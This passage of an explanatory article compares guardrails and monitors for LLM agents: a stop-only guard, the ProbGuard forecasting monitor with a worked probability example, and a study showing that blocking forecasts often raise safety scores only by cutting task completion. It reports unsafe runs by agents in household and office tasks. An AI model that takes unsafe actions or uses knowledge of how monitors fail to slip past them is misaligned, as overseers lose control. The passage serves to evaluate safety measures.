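A guard that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash. The car reached its goal no more often than it did without the guard. A low rate of harm is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail works unless the test also counts what happens after the guardrail stops the agent.

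The main obstacle is that this approach needs a simulator with realistic outcomes, which few companies have for their own work. An operator without one can at least write down a safe way to stop at each stage of a task. For the flight, that might mean reserving the new seat before cancelling the old one.

### Guardrails that predict consequences

Other guardrails try to forecast harm several steps ahead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, which for a household robot might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. It counts how often past runs moved from one combination of facts to another, and uses these frequencies to calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe combination.

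Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it returns with probability 70%, stays away with probability 20%, or exceeds the time limit with probability 10%. If x is the chance that it exceeds the limit before it returns, then

x = 0.10 + 0.20x, which gives x = 12.5%.

If a return ends the danger, the chance of staying safe is 87.5%. A monitor that requires 90% would step in now, before the robot has broken any rule.

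| Monitor's response in household tasks | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop if it is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90%, and let it continue | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at 50%. The forecasts were less impressive in simulated driving. The earliest warning came 39 seconds before a collision, but the setting that produced it also raised an alarm in every safe run. With the setting that raised no false alarms, the earliest warning came 16 seconds before a collision.

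ProbGuard's statistical guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs for the household tasks, but Wang and colleagues used 30 for each task. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything about the past that affects the future. Experts still have to define what counts as unsafe. An operator could instead treat the forecast as a risk score and use CRC to set the threshold, which doesn't require the forecast to be accurate.

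LLMs can make such forecasts without any counting, but these forecasts don't always help. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could request them, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. The table shows a safety score out of 100 for digital office work and the percentage of household tasks that the agents completed with confirmed safety.

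| Agent | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: blocking | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Blocking improved safety for all four agents in office work, but reduced safe completions for three of them in household tasks. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in office work and 3.2 times as many in household tasks. Optional forecasts had little consistent effect.

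The forecasts are part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. Some missed many of the risky actions but still had high overall accuracy because most actions were safe. Several got much worse at spotting risks beyond the first step.

Even in office work, the forecasts may have contributed little to the improvement. When the researchers replaced the forecasts for Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets less done has fewer chances to do harm, just as a gate with random scores can meet its risk budget by holding back more payments. Before paying for a predictive guardrail, an operator can scramble its forecasts and check whether the agent then completes fewer tasks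 at the same level of harm.
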